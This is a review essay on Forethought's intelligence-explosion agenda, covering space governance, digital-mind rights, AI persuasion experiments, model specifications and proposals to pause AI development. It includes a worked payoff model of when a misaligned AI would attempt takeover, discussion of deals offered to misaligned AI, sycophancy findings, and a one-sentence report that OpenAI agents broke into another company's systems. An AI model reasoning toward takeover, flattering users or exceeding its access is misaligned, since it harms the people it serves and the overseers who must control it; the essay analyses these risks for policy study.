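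Strong defences would also prevent outsiders from intervening if a colony tortured people or ran an experiment that might destroy its neighbours. News of a crime could take millions of years to reach anyone able to punish it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent overseer, powerful enough to enforce a short universal code in the new colony and to stop further probes from leaving without a copy of itself. People would have to delay the first launches until they had agreed on the code.

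This would lock in values on the largest possible scale. If the overseers were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The overseers would also need to watch every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the overseers would enforce only the narrow code. No such guarantees exist yet, so for now the proposal is mainly a reason not to launch early.

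### Postponing the decision

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporarily limiting the ownership or use of resources inside the Solar System, or requiring UN approval first. The limits could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System would need broad international consent.

A rule with no immediate effect is easier to sign, but the 1% trigger has problems. If off-world industry doubled every year while Earth's economy stood still, it would go from 1% to parity in under seven years. That leaves little time to enforce limits against companies that profit from ignoring them. The trigger also depends on what counts as the space economy. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, put it at $613 billion in 2024, already about half of 1% of world output, but that total includes satellite television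 and navigation. A useful trigger would have to count only industry that runs on off-world materials or energy.

The Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by use, occupation or any other means. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers companies and whether it covers extracted materials. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues from the left for treating space as a commons, defends the view that the treaty forbids all appropriation. The United States disagrees, and a 2015 law lets its citizens own what they extract. New limits would therefore have to win over the United States, which has the most to gain from having none. The precedent is discouraging, because the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which tried to put lunar resources under international management.

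MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a chance to change this soon, because they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. According to a footnote, they based this mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. They also cite a UN discussion paper about UNISPACE IV, a proposed UN conference on space. Their forecast now looks too optimistic. The previous UNISPACE conference, in 1999, produced a declaration but no treaty. The UN's space committee works by consensus, and its working group on space resources aims to produce a set of non-binding recommended principles in 2027. Such principles could still influence later law, but they would achieve much less than a treaty.

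Orbital data centres may test the rules on space resources before mining does. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that orbital data centres would cost about the same as those on Earth if launch prices fell from about $1,500 a kilogram to about $100. Cheap, constant sunlight would then offset the cost of launching them and of losing failed chips that nobody could replace. Forethought expects that, without transformative AI, orbital data centres will provide little of the world's computing power before 2030 but could account for much of the computing power companies add during the 2030s. Outside experts who spoke to The Intercept (2026) were more sceptical, and some saw little point in the idea even if the engineering worked.

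Forethought also worries that AI developers could avoid regulation by operating in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty leaves each satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, so developers could not escape the law altogether, but they could look for the most lenient registry, as shipowners do.

In March 2026, Forethought included a space governance institute in a list of projects it wanted people to start, but it was "much less confident" about this idea than the others because space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion. That caution seems right. It justifies a few specialists and some easy additions to agreements that countries are already negotiating, such as a clause requiring international consent for missions beyond the Solar System, but the case for a large campaign is weak.

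### What digital minds might be owed

Digital minds are AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, even in animals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say the concept itself may be confused. Even a test would leave other questions open, such as whether anyone has died when an operator deletes one of a thousand nearly identical copies.

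An AI's statements about its own feelings and interests are weak evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to influence them. Customers want companions, romantic partners and imitations of dead relatives, so companies will build AI that acts as if it has feelings, whether or not it does. But owners would be uncomfortable with a product that objected to its work, so companies also have reason to train AI to deny having interests or to say that it enjoys serving. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to farmed chickens, which had no say in being bred to grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s.

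"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" suggests considering rights for digital minds to hold property, make contracts and sue humans who cause harm. A right to leave would have to include a ban on reloading, because an operator could otherwise replace a mind that had quit with an earlier copy of it. The paper also suggests minimum design standards under which a sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave. Another possible rule would ban simulating living people without their consent. The paper calls for research into which of these rights would be desirable and doesn't argue for granting as many as possible.

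A mind trained to love its work could meet all three design standards, since it would never want to refuse or leave. Regulators could close that gap only by controlling what developers train a mind to want, which is much harder to inspect. The standards also apply only to sentient minds, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will agree on which minds those are. A workable law would need to be based on something observable, such as whether a system has lasting memories and pursues its own goals.

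Votes are even harder to allocate, because digital minds can be copied. If each running copy had one vote, a mind that doubled its copies every day would have more votes than a country of 100 million voters within 27 days. Giving one vote to each original would prevent this, but copies that had lived apart for years and become quite different would have to share a vote. Property doesn't raise this problem, because copying a mind doesn't increase the amount of money it holds.

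### Whether rights would make takeover less likely

Giving AI systems rights might also protect humans. An AI system that its owners can retrain or delete at will has little to lose by trying to seize power, and humans who know this have a reason to act against it first. Even if both sides prefer peace, each might find it safer to attack. Rights to own property and make contracts could give the AI a reason to keep the peace, since it would gain from continued trade with people.

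The same rights could also help an AI system take over. Suppose a system values complete control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and life under its present owners at 5. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 5%. If rights raise the value of peace to 30, it needs a chance above 30%, so a system with a 10% chance would attack without the rights but not with them. But if the money and allies that come with those rights raise its chance to 40%, it attacks anyway and is more likely to succeed. These numbers are invented to illustrate that rights reduce the danger only if they improve the AI's life by more than they improve its chance of a successful takeover.

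By this standard, a ban on cruelty is fairly safe because it makes peace more attractive and gives the AI hardly any power. A right to own data centres is much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that concern for AI welfare could also rule out some methods of aligning and controlling AI, which would add to the danger.

A narrower bargain would be between a developer and an individual AI system. Forethought is concerned about a period in which the newest AI is misaligned and very capable, but not yet able to take over by itself. If nobody notices the misalignment, its successors might be able to take over. A developer could offer such a system a reward for admitting that it is misaligned and helping to align later ones. The system would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers often test AI with invented situations and a real offer would look like another test. It also couldn't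 go to court if the developer broke its word.

Forethought has therefore proposed an independent organisation to broker these deals, and in May 2026 it published a draft honesty policy meant to make communication with AI systems credible. A developer that never deceived its AI would have to give up some useful safety tests. One compromise would be to reserve a phrase for true statements and prevent any other use of it. Even then, a deal would appeal mainly to an AI for which extra resources quickly lose value, as is also the case for the rival governments bargaining over power.

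### Early measures and a critic

Some companies and legislatures have already begun to take digital minds seriously, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought hardly anyone would do before an intelligence explosion. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. This is a very limited right to leave, since the user can immediately start a new conversation. In November 2025 the company also promised that, for as long as it exists, it will keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of every model it had released to the public. That guards against wrongful deletion, but a mind that wanted to be deleted might object to it.

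Legislatures have mostly moved the other way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, although scientists can't tell whether they are, and would forbid them to own property. These measures support the paper's claim that people are already setting precedents.

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, called work on AI welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous" in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He saw no evidence that current AI is conscious, and feared that AI that only seemed conscious would deepen some users' delusions and lead others to campaign for its rights. He wanted developers to build AI that doesn't give this impression. AI Frontiers published a broader attack in November 2026, an essay that calls the effective altruism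 movement, which MacAskill helped to found, "too open to handing the future to AI".

Suleyman is right that a convincing display of feeling is poor evidence that an AI feels anything, and that companies profit from producing such displays. But his remedy would also hide the signs if some future system did have interests, and it suits a company that sells AI labour. His objection is strongest against granting AI political or economic power because of how it behaves, and much weaker against letting a model end an abusive conversation, which would do almost no harm if the model feels nothing.

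MacAskill's advice to make early rules temporary also works less well for digital minds than for space resources. Governments can lift a ban on asteroid mining later, and the asteroids will still be there. Rights would be harder to take back from AI systems that had used them to gain money and allies. Waiting also risks harm if some of those systems can suffer, so it makes sense to start with protections that give them little power.

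## Public reasoning and the quality of decisions

The people who set rules for robot armies, asteroids or digital minds will rely on what they read and which advisers they trust, and AI is changing both. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this challenge epistemic disruption. They expect AI to improve people's reasoning on balance, but they describe four ways it could do damage.

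The most familiar threat to public reasoning is mass persuasion. Propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year and digital advertisers hundreds of billions, so there is plenty of money for persuasive AI. People might react by distrusting every argument, including the good ones. AI could also help someone design an ideology that spreads on its own, as the false belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood did for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse think practical failure used to limit how far people could believe nonsense, and that this limit weakens as survival depends less on true beliefs. Finally, AI might discover something as unsettling as evolution once was, and institutions might ignore it.

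MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI will improve public reasoning and decisions by checking facts and arguments, forecasting events and giving advice. An AI fact-checker could answer a viral claim in seconds and discuss it for as long as the reader wanted. An AI forecaster with a long public record might earn enough trust for people to listen to it on questions nobody can check. They expect competition to favour such systems because they assume users prefer honest and reliable models.

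### Experiments on persuasion

When the paper came out, the best evidence for optimism was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

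Some of the same researchers have since tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version produced similar results. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. The model was also far less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, so truth does seem to have an advantage, but only if someone requires the AI to be accurate.

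*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Over a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

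In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that conversations with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

These researchers paid people to sit through one side of an argument. A real campaign has to win voters' attention first, and its opponents will have AI too. So the experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion would affect an election, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have already stopped listening to arguments.

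### Whether users prefer honest AI

The evidence gives less support to the assumption that users prefer honest models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those given the flattering AI became more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

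OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings. Users in early tests had liked the update, but a public outcry led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. People do object to flattery when it is blatant enough, but subtler flattery might never cause an outcry.

Competition should reward honesty where users find out that a model misled them and suffer the consequences, as programmers do when code fails. But a voter is barely affected by their own false belief about tariffs. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point when they explain how harmful ideologies could spread, and it undercuts their hope that the market will select for truth. A net benefit is still possible, but it would take deliberate effort.

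Forecasting is a better case for optimism because anyone can score it. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with people by the average squared error of their probabilities. In October 2025, superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Those scores are equivalent to always giving the true outcome a probability of about 72% and 68% respectively. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, and given how much AI has improved since, the best humans have probably lost most or all of their lead. But a good average over hundreds of questions is weak evidence of how well models can forecast coups or new weapons, where there are few past cases to learn from.

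### Tools, civil servants and leaders

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build tools for reasoning and negotiation now, so that the tools are widely used before an intelligence explosion. Some already exist. In July 2025 the social network X began letting AI write Community Notes, the corrections it attaches to posts, though a note appears only if human raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, groups discussing divisive issues preferred an AI's summary of their common ground over one by a human mediator 56% of the time. That is a modest advantage, and two governments hiding their weapons programmes would be harder to help than people looking for common ground.

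For the harder cases, Forethought has proposed AI intermediaries that would inspect both sides' secrets and report only whether each was keeping its word. Both sides would need to trust the intermediary, which brings back the problem of checking an AI for hidden loyalties.

In early 2025, American and British officials doing sensitive work could not easily use AI models that were available to everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted governments to relax procurement rules, secure confidentiality agreements and start training staff. By August 2025 the US government had deals with OpenAI and Anthropic for about a dollar, and in December the Pentagon opened an AI platform to its staff. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic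 went to court. Besides slow procurement, then, officials face the risk of suddenly losing a tool in a political dispute.

The proposal to support responsible leaders is the vaguest of the set. Under it, investors, customers, journalists and voters would favour AI executives and politicians who are competent, humble and not seeking power for themselves, and governments would pay AI experts more. Few people would object to this, but people disagree about which leaders qualify. Donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation presumably think they are backing the responsible candidates. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched a political fund with over $100 million to back candidates who want light regulation, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger rules.

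### A President's order and the Constitution

The paper gives more attention to model specifications, and they deserve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the President, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. This raises the question of how sure the AI must be before it refuses.

Suppose obeying an unlawful order does harm O, and refusing a lawful one does harm R. The AI should refuse if its probability that the order is unlawful is above

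R / (R + O)

If an AI is ordered to send troops into a state legislature, obeying wrongly might be nine times as bad as refusing wrongly, so it should refuse if the chance that the order is illegal is above 10%. If the order is to shoot down an incoming missile, the ratio might be reversed, and the AI should obey unless it is over 90% sure that the order is illegal. A specification therefore can't set one confidence threshold for all orders. It also needs a middle option, such as holding a non-urgent order until a court has ruled.

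A further difficulty is that a thousand copies of one model will probably all obey a doubtful order or all refuse it, whereas a thousand officers will disagree about it and some will delay carrying it out. A mistake in the model's specification therefore matters far more than one officer's mistake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI to refuse to help with extreme power-seeking, even when it is legal. That could stop an elected leader from dismantling democracy by legal means. It also means a company's employees decide which lawful orders from an elected government go too far, and many voters would object to that with good reason.

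Anthropic has partly done this. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the absolute ban covers only flagrant cases and leaves the doubtful presidential order to Claude's judgement. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to some specialised models, and a military system might well be one.

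### Researchers' leverage and the trigger point

AI researchers could press for such rules, because companies need their work and can't easily replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain red lines. They would have to organise soon, because threatening to quit will give them little leverage once AI can do the research.

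The closest thing to a union so far is a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. But nobody threatened to stop work, and the employees probably weren't organising against their bosses, since bosses signed the letter too.

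If each advance in AI is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that an intelligence explosion has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, for example when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers.

MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) proposes what should follow such a trigger. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks and economic data, would declare that the threshold had been crossed. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties on weapons, space, digital minds and AI itself. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. A month is very short for this, but MacAskill expects most of the drafting to happen beforehand, as it did for many national constitutions. The plan also requires the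 leading country to be more than a month ahead. He shared it as unfinished work that he didn't plan to pursue.

By late 2026 the companies had published several numbers that look comparable to the 50% mark:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development work that AI leads under human supervision, August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic's work in which AI at least collaborates, August 2026 | over 90% |
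| Anthropic's work that AI does fully autonomously, August 2026 | none |
| AI agents' share of all hours worked in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | about 76% |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided, October 2026 | 46% |

Chan and colleagues cite the 26% figure, which was 1% five months earlier. It measures the share of tasks, which may differ from the share of labour. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them.

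The 46% in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is agents' success rate on jobs that researchers chose to give them. Researchers presumably keep back many jobs that they expect an agent to fail, so even if agents completed every job they were given, AI might still be doing far less than half the research. Success rates also vary widely around this average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that run models.

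The 76% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By that measure, OpenAI passed 50% around June. But an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

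Depending on the measure, the trigger point is still some way off or passed months ago. A company that faced a pause at 50% would have a strong incentive to choose the measure that gave 26%. This is a good argument for MacAskill's panel, and for the embedded auditors and compulsory reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend. OpenAI also wants a legal duty to report progress. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is becoming harder to measure how good AI is at this kind of research.

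### Slowing down, pausing or starting earlier

MacAskill and Moorhouse would like the intelligence explosion to go more slowly, and they suggest three ways to slow it. One is for the leading country to build a big enough lead that it could slow down at the most dangerous point, ideally after promising to share the benefits with the countries behind it. Those countries would have to believe the promise.

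Governments could also pass rules that are useful for other reasons, such as compulsory safety tests before release, which would slow the peak as a side effect. These rules would need international agreement, or the countries without them would gain. A rule aimed at the most dangerous systems may also mostly redirect research to other systems. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models absorbed about 85% of what was freed. Such a shift could still be worthwhile if the other systems are safer.

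The third suggestion is to start the explosion earlier, which could make its peak gentler. As an invented example, suppose AI can automate research once hardware multiplied by software efficiency reaches a million, and software efficiency can never exceed 100,000. If the world reaches that threshold with hardware at 10,000 and software at 100, software can still improve a thousandfold at AI speed. If people work harder on software now, the world might reach the threshold sooner, with both at 1,000. Software could then improve only a hundredfold more, and there would be a tenth as much hardware to run AI researchers on.

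Colbourn calls the idea "terrible and reckless" because nobody knows at what point AI begins to improve itself. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made a software-driven explosion happen sooner or become more likely. This is a large concession, since the idea is to bring the explosion forward. An earlier start would certainly leave less time for alignment research, while the gentler peak depends on guesses about how far software can improve.

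Colbourn also complained that the paper never mentions a pause or moratorium. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill perhaps should have stressed that pausing is an option, though he was more doubtful than Colbourn that a pause would be feasible or useful.

MacAskill later went further in the other direction and leaned towards thinking that speeding up AI was "mildly good" for the moment, though he said he kept changing his mind. He wrote this in an online exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which two MIRI researchers call for a global halt. He thought speeding up would stretch out the intelligence explosion, leave it more constrained by computing power and wake society up earlier. He also thought that being able to slow down later would be extremely valuable.

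His 2026 convention plan is consistent with that position because the pause comes only at the threshold. But the case for speeding up applies to the period before AI takes over research, and Anthropic's figures suggest that much of that period has passed. Society has also become somewhat more aware of AI, so an early start would achieve less.

Leading AI companies have become more supportive of slowing down, at least in their public statements. Anthropic thinks the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", The Decoder reports. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into another company's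 systems. But the signatories of the July letter acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Most of them weren't asking for a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not strapping a rocket to it.

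### New priorities and influence

Forethought's priorities had shifted by March 2026. Its list of projects from that month, ordered roughly by how excited it was about them, began with an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including their honesty and how they behave when the stakes are very high. The organisation would compare how models behave in long conversations, or among other AI systems, with their developers' specifications. The 2025 paper had included model specifications as one of several ways to improve decisions. Forethought now argues that AI character affects most other problems, and has followed this up with essays such as *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (Forethought, 2026).

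Next on the list was AI that could do big-picture strategic research, followed by checks for sabotage and hidden loyalties, deals with misaligned AI, and tools for reasoning and coordination. The tools had also become more ambitious. One would score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises, giving them a reason to speak carefully. The researchers' coalition came last, after the space institute. Slowing the intelligence explosion wasn't on the list, perhaps only because it is hard to turn into a start-up project.

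The shift towards character makes sense because a few companies write the specifications and revise them often, and a single document shapes the advice millions of people get. The shift also makes the plan more dependent on those companies, since an outside evaluator can embarrass a developer but can't force it to change anything.

Most of the evidence for the agenda's influence comes from Forethought's own fundraising page. Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on the problem rankings of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put extreme concentration of power second, and led to a venture capital fund for AI safety. It also says it advises staff at leading AI companies and that its researchers contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. These claims are plausible and fairly specific, but they mostly concern people who were already worried about AI. Chan and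 colleagues' call for AI that follows the law is close to Forethought's position, but Davidson is a co-author, so it is weak evidence that the idea has spread independently.
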